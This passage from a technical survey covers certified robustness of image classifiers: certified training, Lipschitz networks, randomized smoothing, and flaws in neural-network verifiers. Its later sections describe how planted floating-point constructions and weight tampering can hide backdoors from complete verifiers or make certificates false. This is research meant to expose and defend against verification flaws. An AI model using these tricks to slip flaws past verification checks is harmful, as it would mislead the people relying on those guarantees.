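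AD-CERT reached 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, with 79.21% clean accuracy. When its designers reran CC-Dist in the same software with the same teacher, CC-Dist reached 59.80% certified accuracy. This comparison probably exaggerates AD-CERT's advantage, because it used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and De Palma's own six runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.43% with little variation. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.65 percentage points higher than the average of those six runs, and its clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower.

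### Certified accuracy at 2/255

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos argue that comparing single networks is misleading, because each training method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They made 300 training runs for each method and measured both accuracies for every network, using fast incomplete bounds for certified accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on some of the best networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

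The table includes one network from each of these searches, labelled "retuned". All the networks except the first are CNN-7s, with five convolutional and two fully connected layers. A CNN-7 for CIFAR-10 has about 17.2 million parameters, nearly all in the first fully connected layer.

| Training | Source | ReLUs | Clean | Attack | Certified | Verification, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
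| Convex bound | Tjeng and colleagues | 6,244 | 60.86% | 51.77% | 49.80% | 22 |
| Adversarial (CC-Dist's teacher) | De Palma | 230,000 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% | – |
| Intervals only, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 230,000 | 69.18% | – | 55.99% | 7 |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 230,000 | 76.33% | – | 60.94% | 27 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 230,000 | 79.87% | – | 64.54% | 47 |
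| SABR, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 230,000 | 81.96% | – | 64.11% | 52 |
| CC-IBP | De Palma | 230,000 | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% | 7 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 230,000 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 11 |
| AD-CERT | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* | 230,000 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 26 |
| Certified training, 2026 competition benchmark | Konstantin Kaulen | 230,000 | 83.54% | 72.62% | 66.04% | At least 66 |

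The verification times come from different machines and time limits, so they show only the order of magnitude. The times for the retuned methods are averages over all the networks that α,β-CROWN checked. De Palma extrapolated the times for CC-IBP and CC-Dist from 500 images. The full test set takes about 20 hours at 7 seconds per image and six days at 52 seconds. Checking the finished CC-Dist network takes much longer than training it and its teacher, which took about five hours.

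Much of the verification time goes to a few hard images. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. The best networks were nearly the same under both limits, although the longer one allowed somewhat more images to be certified.

The competition network has the highest certified accuracy and the highest clean accuracy of the certifiably trained networks. The ranking below it is less clear. Retuned SABR, which has no teacher, does about as well as CC-Dist, so careful tuning can apparently improve a network as much as distillation does. De Palma's repeated runs are still good evidence that a teacher helps when the other settings stay the same.

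Differences of half a percentage point mean little, because when Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retrained their networks with different random seeds, the results had a standard deviation of up to about 0.5 points. Their search also trained each configuration only once, which favours lucky runs.

A more serious problem is that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. De Palma's main results and those of Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos both rely on such tuning. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos repeated the search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, every method produced worse networks at 2/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training generalises. Part of the drop may come from training on fewer images. The certificates for individual test images are unaffected, but the percentages in the table are probably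 somewhat higher than they would be on new photographs.

### What certified training gives up

The most visible loss is in clean accuracy. At 2/255, CC-Dist's first student labelled 81.55% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 88.23% for its teacher. At 8/255 the figures were 55.13% and 78.16%, a gap of 23 percentage points. Even the teacher's clean accuracy is well below the 95.76% of the best adversarially trained vision transformer.

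Certified training has also not yet benefited from the large architectures that do best elsewhere. Interval errors grow with depth, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. De Palma tried CC-Dist on a ResNet-18, a deeper network with connections that skip layers, and got 74.01% clean and 53.63% certified accuracy at 2/255. The branch-and-bound tool did not support this architecture, so the certified figure comes from CROWN alone and would probably rise with a complete verifier. But clean accuracy, which does not depend on the verifier, was also more than seven points below the CNN-7's.

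Using the larger network only as a teacher did not help either. On TinyImageNet, a ResNet-18 teacher was more accurate than a CNN-7 teacher, but its student had lower certified accuracy (26.09% versus 27.40%). De Palma had trained the ResNet for fewer passes through the data and hopes that longer training will change the result.

Width seems to be less of a problem than depth. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos compared five architectures at 2/255, a CNN-7 with twice as many convolutional filters gave very strong results, although some standard CNN-7s and five-layer networks were also among the best. But wider networks are harder to verify. In the competition benchmark, α,β-CROWN left more than twice as many images undecided on the wide CNN-7 as on the standard one.

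The gap between attack and certified accuracy on the certifiably trained CNN-7s is now fairly small. It is 3.3 percentage points for AD-CERT, 6.2 for CC-Dist and 6.6 for the competition network. At 8/255 it is about one point for AD-CERT and CC-Dist. A perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most these amounts, so further progress depends mostly on training.

A much larger gap separates these networks from the best adversarially trained ones. Huang, Chen and Lin's best vision transformer has 91.74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, about 18 points more than CC-Dist's teacher. The teacher's first student is another 2.6 points lower, and images that the verifier cannot certify account for 6.1 more. Most of the difference between 91.74% and that student's certified accuracy of 64.60% therefore arises before certified training begins, from a smaller network and less training data.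 Synthetic images alone may account for much of it, since they improved Huang, Chen and Lin's WideResNet by almost ten points.

At a perturbation size of 8/255, better training methods have raised certified accuracy only slightly. Interval training with Shi and colleagues' improvements reached 34.97% in 2021, and AD-CERT reached 35.84% in 2026. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound do better at this size, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits there.

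## What can be guaranteed without searching?

If a network's scores can change only slowly as its input changes, a large enough margin between the top two scores proves that the prediction is robust. Designers can build such a limit into the network. Certifying an input then takes one run of the network and one division, without splitting ReLUs into cases.

### From a margin to a radius

The limit is the network's Lipschitz constant. Let $f(x)$ be the list of ten scores. The network has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the ℓ2 norm if, for any two images,

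$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x'-x\|_2 .$$

Suppose an attacker moves the car photograph by a distance $r$. The list of scores then moves by at most $Lr$. To turn "automobile" into "truck", the attacker can lower the automobile score by $a$ and raise the truck score by $b$, with $a^2+b^2 \le L^2r^2$. The sum $a+b$ is largest when the two are equal, which gives $\sqrt2\,Lr$. The margin cannot fall further than that, so the label cannot flip at any distance below

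$$R = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) get the same factor in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* by showing that the margin's Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt2\,L$.

The car's margin is 1.3. If $L$ is 5, the radius is 1.3/7.07, or about 0.18. That is 47/255, enough for a certificate at 36/255 but not at 72/255. If $L$ is 20, the radius is only 12/255.

A large margin therefore means little unless the Lipschitz constant $L$ is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a margin of only 0.34, by the formula, but its certified radius is about 0.24. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would not increase the certified radius, because $L$ grows by the same factor as the margin.

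### Keeping the constant at one

The Lipschitz constant of a layer of weights is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. For a ReLU the constant is 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid $L$ for the whole network, but it is usually far too large. Ten layers that can each double a difference give 1,024, even if no pair of images has its difference doubled at every layer. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, note that computing the network's exact constant is NP-hard.

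Designers get round this by giving every layer a constant of 1, most often with orthogonal weight matrices, which satisfy $W^\top W = I$. Such a matrix preserves distances exactly:

$$\|Wx-Wx'\|_2^2=(x-x')^\top W^\top W\,(x-x')=\|x-x'\|_2^2 .$$

A layer that shrinks differences would also stay within the limit, but it would tend to shrink the margin, and therefore the certified radius.

Ordinary training steps do not keep a matrix orthogonal. One remedy adds a penalty to the loss, but this only brings the weights close to orthogonality. Another trains an unrestricted matrix $\theta$ and converts it, for instance by taking the matrix exponential of $\theta-\theta^\top$, which is always orthogonal. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, this exponential is a rotation whose angle is learned in training. A third changes the optimiser so that each step from an orthogonal matrix produces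 another orthogonal matrix.

ReLUs erase differences between negative values, so many of these networks instead use an activation called MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs and keeps both. For example, it turns (−3, 2) into (2, −3). Attention, the central operation of a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies parts of the input by one another. The vision transformers with the best attack accuracy therefore cannot be certified this way unless their design changes.

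Training also has to produce large margins. With $L=1$, a certificate at radius 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2. A common loss subtracts a similar amount from the correct class's score, so that the correct class has to lead by at least that much.

### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) scaled this kind of network up to two billion parameters. Earlier designs needed a lot of computation because they converted matrices at every training step. LipNeXt's optimiser instead removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, then multiplies the weights by the exponential of a small matrix. Because the steps are small, a few terms of the exponential series are usually enough. The approximation errors still add up, so after each pass through the data the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

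Instead of using convolutions, LipNeXt combines neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some channels one position in each direction. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if all it does is shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. These shifts are therefore the only such convolutions that keep the bound tight.

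The table compares LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with two earlier designs, AOL and BRONet. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three ℓ2 budgets. The generated images come from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
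| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Generated training images help more than the new architecture, at least at the larger budgets. They raise the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 11.6 points at 108/255, where it beats BRONet trained with the same kind of data by only 0.4 points. Without them, the larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at 72/255 and 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With them, doubling the size to 512 million parameters adds 4.5 points of clean accuracy but less than one point at either of those budgets.

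The two-billion-parameter version is for ImageNet, where it has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255.

The October 2026 review by Brau and colleagues includes no newer CIFAR-10 record for Lipschitz networks. It cites a finding that doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the methods in a 2023 benchmark, but that benchmark predates LipNeXt.

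### SortNet and the 8/255 record

Orthogonal matrices preserve ℓ2 distances. In the ℓ∞ norm, a Lipschitz constant of $L$ means a change of size $\epsilon$ can move every score by up to $L\epsilon$. The correct score can fall by that much while a rival score rises as much, so the certified radius is $m(x)/(2L)$.

An ordinary unit has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most 1 only if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. A unit that averages 3,072 inputs meets this condition, but changing one input from 0 to 1 changes its output by only 1/3,072, so it is poor at detecting whether any input is on. The maximum of the inputs also has a constant of 1, and the same change can raise it by 1.

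Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that adding layers does not solve the problem. For simple yes-or-no rules on $d$ inputs, such as "all of them are on", there are datasets on which a network built from these units cannot have a certified radius above $1/(2d)$, while a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches 1/2. With 3,072 inputs, $1/(2d)$ is about 0.04 of a step on the 0 to 255 scale.

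The paper's own network, SortNet, avoids this limit because each unit sorts its inputs before weighting them. Sorting thousands of values for every unit would be slow, so SortNet makes each weight a constant fraction of the one before it. The weighted sum then equals, on average, the maximum of a random subset of the inputs, so training can draw a subset and take its maximum instead of sorting.

At 8/255, SortNet, a Lipschitz network, has 54.84% clean accuracy, 41.50% accuracy under PGD and 40.39% certified accuracy. This 2022 result still appears to be the best certified accuracy at that budget. In 2026, De Palma called Lipschitz methods "the unquestioned state-of-the-art" at 8/255, and AD-CERT, a ReLU network, reached 35.84% certified accuracy. Certifying the whole test set took SortNet 8 seconds on one GPU. At 2/255, the 2026 competition's ReLU network does better than SortNet. It certifies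 66.04% of the images but needs branch and bound, while the best SortNet variant certifies 56.94%.

### A vote under noise

Randomized smoothing can start from any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, runs the classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. If the winning label has probability $p$ under this noise, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

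$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. When $p$ is one half or less, this formula gives no certificate.

The formula is easiest to understand for a classifier with a flat boundary at distance $R$ from the image. Noise leaves the image on the right side with probability $\Phi(R/\sigma)$, so a 90% vote puts the boundary 1.28 standard deviations away. A flat boundary is the worst case for a given vote, so the radius is safe for every classifier. According to Brau and colleagues, smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz constant, because $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, as a function of the image, has a constant of $1/\sigma$ for any original classifier.

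The noise has to be much larger than the changes it protects against. At $\sigma=0.25$, a typical value moves by about 64 steps, and the whole change has a length of about 14. Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images, so *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) removes the noise with a diffusion model before passing each copy to a vision transformer. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, use the diffusion model itself as the classifier. It denoises the image once for each class, as if the image showed a car, a truck and so on, and usually predicts the class with the smallest error.

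### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it from samples. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to select the label and 10,000 fresh ones to estimate how often the classifier predicts it. From the count of those predictions, the evaluator calculates a lower bound on $p$ that is correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is usually 0.001.

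If the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains, and the image does not count as certified. This happens with 5,100 votes out of 10,000, where the bound is about 0.494. With 51,000 out of 100,000, the bound rises to 0.505, which gives a radius of only 0.003.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound is only 0.9993, so at $\sigma=0.25$ no radius can exceed 0.80. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that with a diffusion denoiser and $\sigma=0.25$, certified accuracy is 57.02% at a radius of 0.5 and, because of this limit, zero at 1.0. With $\sigma=1$, it is 32.17% at 0.5 and 19.34% at 1.0.

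The paper's own method uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image, and certifies that choice too. Its certified accuracy is 45.27% at radius 0.5 and still 17.84% at radius 1.25, but accuracy at small radii is somewhat lower because the noise level varies by image.

Sun and colleagues took 14 seconds on a single GPU to certify one image with 10,000 copies, or 23 seconds with the second network. At 14 seconds per image, certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set would take about 39 hours. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* used 100,000 copies per image.

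Chen and colleagues report the highest ℓ2 figures, for a smoothed diffusion classifier with 91.2% clean accuracy. The table lists these figures beside those for the largest CIFAR-10 LipNeXt.

| ℓ2 budget | Method | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | LipNeXt | 81.7% |
| 0.25 (64/255) | Smoothed diffusion classifier | 82.2% |
| 72/255 | LipNeXt | 68.6% |
| 108/255 | LipNeXt | 55.8% |
| 0.5 (128/255) | Smoothed diffusion classifier | 70.7% |
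| 0.75 (191/255) | Smoothed diffusion classifier | 54.5% |

A certificate at 64/255 also covers 36/255, so smoothing certifies at least as many images as LipNeXt at all three of LipNeXt's budgets. Smoothing's results depend heavily on the classifier that casts the votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* reports a certified accuracy of 39.17% at a radius of 0.5 for an ordinary ResNet-110 with $\sigma=0.25$, and 23.95% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images.

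These percentages do not carry the same guarantee. A smoothing certificate can be false if the random draw is unlucky. With $\alpha=0.001$ and 10,000 test images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten. The certificate also applies to the exact vote over all possible noise, which no computer can calculate. A deployed system estimates that vote from new noise samples for each photograph, so it may abstain or, occasionally, return a different label even where the certificate is valid.

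LipNeXt's certificates have no such error rate. Each covers every allowed image if the value of $L$ is correct and rounding does not interfere. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* shows that rounding can interfere.

### Budgets in different norms

LipNeXt's 81.7% is for an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 and the competition network's 66.04% is for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, so these figures do not show that LipNeXt is more robust. An ℓ∞ change of 2/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 111/255, which slightly exceeds even the 108/255 budget at which LipNeXt also has a result.

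A large enough ℓ2 certificate also holds for ℓ∞ changes. A radius of 0.5 is 128/255, which is more than 111/255, so the 70.7% accuracy that Chen and colleagues certify at that radius is also a guaranteed minimum for ℓ∞ changes of 2/255. That is higher than the competition network's 66.04%, though the guarantee is only statistical.

The conversion is much less useful at 8/255, where the ℓ2 length grows to 443/255, or 1.74. Sun and colleagues' method certifies 8.83% of images at a radius of 1.75, compared with SortNet's 40.39% at 8/255. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite proofs that smoothing cannot give useful ℓ∞ guarantees for budgets well above $1/\sqrt d$. For CIFAR-10, $1/\sqrt d$ is 4.6/255, although the proofs do not determine the constant factor.

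An ℓ∞ certificate guarantees very little about ℓ2 changes. A certificate at 2/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to 2/255, because an attacker can put the whole change into one pixel value.

### Images without a certificate

Unlike a complete verifier, Lipschitz bounds and smoothing return only a radius, never an adversarial example. An image whose radius is smaller than the budget may still be robust.

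The Lipschitz formula assumes that the margin falls at the steepest possible rate all the way to the boundary, which is true for few images. Chiron and colleagues trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of 128 and 88.55% clean accuracy. A certificate at 36/255 requires a margin above 25, and only 0.77% of the test images got one. Yet 32.76% of the images withstood AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is more than three times as large. Nearly all of those images lack a certificate, but it seems unlikely that nearly all of them can be flipped within 36/255.

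A tighter constant reduces this gap but lowers clean accuracy. With a constant of 4, Chiron and colleagues certified 62.12% of the images, but the network labelled only 78.17% of the unaltered images correctly.

Chen and colleagues had the same problem with a single constant for the whole network. They first derived a Lipschitz constant for an unsmoothed diffusion classifier, which gave an average certified radius of 0.156 and could not give one above 0.39. Smoothing the classifier let them calculate each image's radius from the vote at that image, and the certified radii became much larger.

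If an image is not certified and an attack finds no adversarial example for it, only an exhaustive search could determine whether one exists. α,β-CROWN, which performs such a search, already leaves hundreds of images undecided on CNN-7 networks, and LipNeXt's largest CIFAR-10 network has about 30 times as many parameters as those.

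## Can a robustness proof be wrong?

Researchers have found false certificates from several leading verifiers. A certificate can be false because the verifier has a bug, or because rounding errors in otherwise correct code lead to a wrong answer. A proof can also be correct for the network as a mathematical formula but may not hold for the program that people run, because the program computes something slightly different.

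### Why a certificate is hard to check

Checking a reported adversarial example requires running the network once and measuring the example's distance from the original image. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the competition's organisers did this in 2025, running every reported counterexample through the same standard software and ignoring the outputs that the tools had submitted, some of which did not match. If the deployed program does the checking, bugs and rounding errors in the verifier no longer matter.

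A certificate covers every allowed image, so no number of test runs can confirm it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) points out that verifiers typically supply no evidence that others can check when they report that no counterexample exists.

In the 2023 competition, Marabou, a verifier that uses the simplex algorithm as Reluplex does, reported proofs for every query in a benchmark of small vision transformers. No participant had found a counterexample to any of these queries, so no result contradicted Marabou's. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. Many of the images may still be robust, since a faulty proof can have a true conclusion.

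### Planting counterexamples to expose bugs

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, also called SoundnessBench, in which the right answer to many queries is known in advance. They made each of its networks as follows:

1. They drew 20 random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 values and gave each one of two labels at random.
2. For ten of the inputs, they planted a counterexample by shifting every value by 98% to 100% of the budget, which was 0.2 or 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.
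3. They trained the network to mislabel the planted points and used adversarial training to make it label other nearby points correctly.
4. They attacked the trained network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and kept only the planted counterexamples that stayed hidden.

The two aims in the third step conflict. If the wrong class wins by a large margin at the planted point, attacks find that point more easily, so the training loss does not reward a lead above 0.01. Training on new perturbations can also undo what the network learned from earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the 300 most recent perturbations of each input. When they used only the latest one, no counterexample stayed hidden. In the two networks they measured, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 away from a correctly labelled point.

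The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 inputs with hidden counterexamples, so a proof of robustness for any of those inputs must be false. Each verifier had 100 seconds per query.

| Verifier | Networks with false proofs | False proofs on those networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting ReLUs | Two convolutional networks with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting ReLUs | The same two | 10 of 10 |
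| Marabou, 2023 version | Two vision transformers and a convolutional network with tanh units | 29 of 30 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | None (does not support transformers) | – |
| PyRAT | None (does not support transformers) | – |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from one bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces patches of an image with their averages, and the library computed bounds as if the distance between neighbouring patches always equalled their width. When it didn't, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. The developers have since fixed the bug. Comparing the two verifiers would not have exposed it, because they shared it. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to a commercial solver.

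No verifier gave a false proof on the benchmark's plain ReLU networks, the kind that most branch-and-bound certificates for CIFAR-10 cover. This is only weak evidence that those certificates are sound, because the benchmark's inputs have at most 75 values, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues kept the inputs small because verifiers often fail to finish on larger networks, which would leave their bugs hidden.

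The benchmark can also miss large errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the budget and the bounds inside the network. The tools produced no false proof until the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network. When the tools were instead made to discard new branch-and-bound cases at random, they produced a false proof only after losing 38% to 45% of the cases. This is probably because the networks are too hard for the tools. With the same splitting method, the unbroken versions proved only 35% of the ordinary queries on this architecture, so a tool with a subtle bug may run out of time before it completes a false proof.

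### Rounding inside the verifier

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of binary digits. The common float32 format has 24 and float64 has 53. Each operation rounds its result to a number that the format can represent, so a small number can vanish when the computer adds it to a large one. In float64,

$$(2^{54}+1)-2^{54}=0, \qquad\text{but}\qquad (2^{54}-2^{54})+1=1.$$

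In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a small network around a sum of this kind. The network adds the 1 last, gets the right total and assigns some inputs to a second class. They tested Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier on this network. The solver inside the verifier may add the numbers in a different order, and if it loses the 1, it finds no inputs in the second class. In all 8,500 settings tested, with each of three solvers, the verifier reported that no input belonged to that class.

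A weight of 2^54 would look suspicious, so Zombori and colleagues spread it over 20 or 50 layers, with weights averaging about 6.5 or 2.1. This version fooled the verifier with all three solvers in more than 92% of cases, and in every case where the product of the weights exceeded 2^54. They also added the construction to an MNIST classifier as a backdoor. It switches on when the top-left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image, is brighter than 0.05, and the verifier completely fails to detect it. Changing the weights very slightly defeats this attack, presumably because the large numbers then no longer cancel. Zombori and colleagues suspect that other numerical attacks are possible.

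Rounding can also inflate a certified radius. Toby Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* cites work by Jin and colleagues, who found adversarial examples between the true radius and the inflated one.

### When the deployed program differs from the model

A proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs it, because the program rounds too. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, studied five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The five are mathematically equivalent, but their rounding errors differ, and so do the scores they produce. Jia and Rinard attacked certificates from Tjeng and colleagues' verifier in three steps:

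1. They darkened a certified test image until the verifier was only just able to certify it.
2. They used the verifier to find the allowed image with the lowest margin, which was barely above zero.
3. They changed that image's pixel values at random by up to 0.0000002 at a time, and kept the changes that lowered the margin in the real program.

Researchers tested darkened versions of 32 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation bound of 2/255. The verifier had certified all of these images as robust, but the researchers found adversarial examples for between 6 and 25 of them, depending on how the convolutions were computed. The highest number came from a fast method with larger rounding errors. On MNIST, they found adversarial examples for between 1 and 7 of 32 images.

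Jia and Rinard chose the brightness of these images to make the certificates as fragile as possible, so the results do not show how many certificates for ordinary photographs are false. Most photographs probably have more margin. Looser verifiers also leave slack that can absorb rounding errors. One of them, CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still fool CROWN, but only with a network they designed for the purpose.

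Lipschitz certificates also leave slack. Murray tested whether that slack is enough to prevent false certificates, using a certifier that computes with exact fractions and that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. Murray found false certificates on normally trained networks, but only for ℓ2 budgets of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.141 (36/255), a PGD search found no adversarial example for any certified test image.

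An attacker who controls the weights can do much more. Murray added 4 million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost completely, so the certificates hardly change. In float32, the huge intermediate values cause rounding errors that are large compared with the true scores. The network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but PGD found adversarial examples for 370 (7.9%) of the certified test images.

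Murray's own check subtracts an allowance for these errors. It certifies an image $x$ if, for every wrong class $j$,

$$\hat m_j(x) - L_j\,\epsilon - E_j(x) - E_j(x,\epsilon) > 0.$$

Here $\hat m_j(x)$ is the correct class's computed lead over class $j$, and $L_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of that lead. $E_j(x)$ bounds the rounding error at the original image, and $E_j(x,\epsilon)$ bounds it at every allowed image. A larger Lipschitz constant cannot replace these two terms, because rounding can shift the scores by a fixed amount even when two images are almost identical.

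The table shows how much worse this makes the results on CIFAR-10 for a network with 57.74% clean accuracy. The middle column also counts images that the network labels wrongly but consistently.

| Check at an ℓ2 budget of 0.141 | All certified images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic assumed | 46.12% | 35.95% |
| Worst-case allowance for float32 rounding | 18.90% | 16.96% |
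| Allowance tightened by running a float64 copy | 32.95% | 27.52% |

Most of the lost certificates are probably true, since PGD found no adversarial example for any of them. The allowance for rounding error is large because these errors grow with the size of the numbers in the calculation. A CIFAR-10 image, treated as a list of 3,072 values, has a Euclidean length about 207 times the perturbation budget. The ratio was 35 for a set of handwritten characters, and a network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points of its certified images.

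In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker can also build a backdoor that the computing environment triggers. Murray describes their backdoors, which switch on when a computer adds numbers in a particular order or uses a particular precision. A unit built on the float64 sum above could work this way, because it outputs 1 on one machine and 0 on another. The image can be ordinary, and a proof that assumes one order of addition does not apply to a machine that uses another.

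### The cost of accounting for rounding

A verifier can protect its own calculations by rounding outward (lower bounds down, upper bounds up), so that the computed range always contains the true one. PyRAT does this. To cover the deployed program as well, a verifier must allow for each rounding step in the network, and these allowances can add up to more than the margin. Murray ran ERAN, a verifier that makes such allowances, on the same CIFAR-10 network with a small ℓ∞ budget. Its certified accuracy fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though the test counted only part of the float32 rounding. With float16, a format with 11 binary digits, neither ERAN nor Murray's certifier could certify any image.

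The guarantee also depends on how the program does its arithmetic. Jia and Rinard warn that a faster convolution method or a lower-precision chip could invalidate it. They also reject verifying a slightly larger budget than the one reported as a safeguard, because the rounding error may be larger than the difference between the two budgets.

A verifier that computes with exact fractions avoids rounding errors but is slow. Tobler and colleagues' certifier needed tens of hours to bound how much the CIFAR-10 network's first layer can amplify a difference between two inputs. Murray obtained nearly identical bounds for the whole network in 19.5 seconds by using float64 and tracking the rounding error. Murray checked the theory with a theorem prover, but the float64 certifier is an unverified Python program, so it could still contain a bug.

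Another option is to restrict the network's weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are coarse enough, the program can round away its numerical errors and match the verified model exactly. Jia and Rinard proposed this in 2020, when there was relatively little work on training and verifying such networks for robustness.

Most verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, still assume that both the network and the verifier compute with exact arithmetic. The 66.04% certified accuracy that α,β-CROWN reached on a CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 therefore applies to an idealised version of that network that computes without rounding. If nobody has tampered with the weights, rounding should affect only the few images whose smallest margin is extremely close to zero.

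### Proofs that another program can check

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a mature verifier as a complex library that would be close to infeasible to verify directly. Instead, the verifier can write out a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that only the checker then has to be correct.

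Isac and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to produce proofs. Each proof follows the tree of cases that Marabou explored and must show that every final case contains no counterexample. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear conditions has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction, such as 2.5 < 2, so the proof only has to list the weights for each final case.

The network with two ReLUs from the section on verifiers has the margin $2.5-h_1-h_2$, so its label can flip only if $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 2.5. At $\epsilon=1$, a proof needs three cases:

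- With $h_1$ off, $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is at most 2, so the sum is at most 2.
- With $h_1$ on and $h_2$ off, $h_2$ is 0 and $h_1$ is at most 2, so the sum is again at most 2.
- With both on, adding $h_1=x_1+x_2$ and $h_2=x_1-x_2$ gives $h_1+h_2=2x_1$, which is at most 2.

A checker repeats the arithmetic and confirms that the cases cover every combination. It can do both without information about how the verifier chose its splits.

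Producing proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had used for Reluplex. Checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it. Those networks are far smaller than a CIFAR-10 classifier, and a proof grows with the number of cases, so a hard CIFAR-10 query could produce an enormous one. Marro and Lombardi's complexity result also suggests that some robust images have no short proof at all.

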